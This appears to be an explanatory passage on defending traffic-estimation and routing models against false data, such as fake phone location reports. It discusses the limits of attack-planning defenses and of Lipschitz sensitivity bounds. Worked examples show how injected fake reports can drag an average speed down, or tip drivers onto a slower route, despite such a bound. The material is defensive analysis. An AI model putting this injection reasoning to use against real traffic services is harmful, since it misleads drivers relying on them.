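The planner also needs a complete list of possible attacks, and assuming that one is available may be as unrealistic as assuming that an attacker knows everything about the signals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the false flows on different roads as independent, although a real attacker might coordinate them. They also don't know how the amount of computation grows with the size of the network.

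### Making the model less sensitive

A defender can also make the model less sensitive to false data, for example by keeping its Lipschitz constant K small. A small K limits how much the output can change for each unit of change in the data. Wang and colleagues call this approach promising in their survey. Researchers can already estimate K for how a trained deep network's output changes with its inputs, but estimating it for how the result of training changes with the data remains difficult. Wang and colleagues leave methods for fixing a model that isn't Lipschitz continuous to future work.

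An attack can succeed even when K is small, because the bound limits the effect of changing existing reports but not of adding new ones. If a service averages 100 speed reports, changing one of them by 10 mph shifts the average by only 0.1 mph. But if one real car is doing 30 mph on a street and an attacker adds 99 phones moving at 3 mph, the average falls to about 3 mph.

Lower sensitivity also makes a model less accurate when traffic really slows. To be useful, an estimate has to follow a real drop from 60 to 20 mph, so it will also follow false readings that show the same drop. A model that responded half as strongly would estimate 40 mph in both cases, which halves the effect of the attack but also misses half of the real slowdown.

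Even a small error can matter if a decision depends on it. Suppose two routes take 15 and 15.4 minutes, and the bound guarantees the attacker can't change either estimate by more than half a minute. The attacker can still make the slower route look faster, and every driver who follows the app may then take it.
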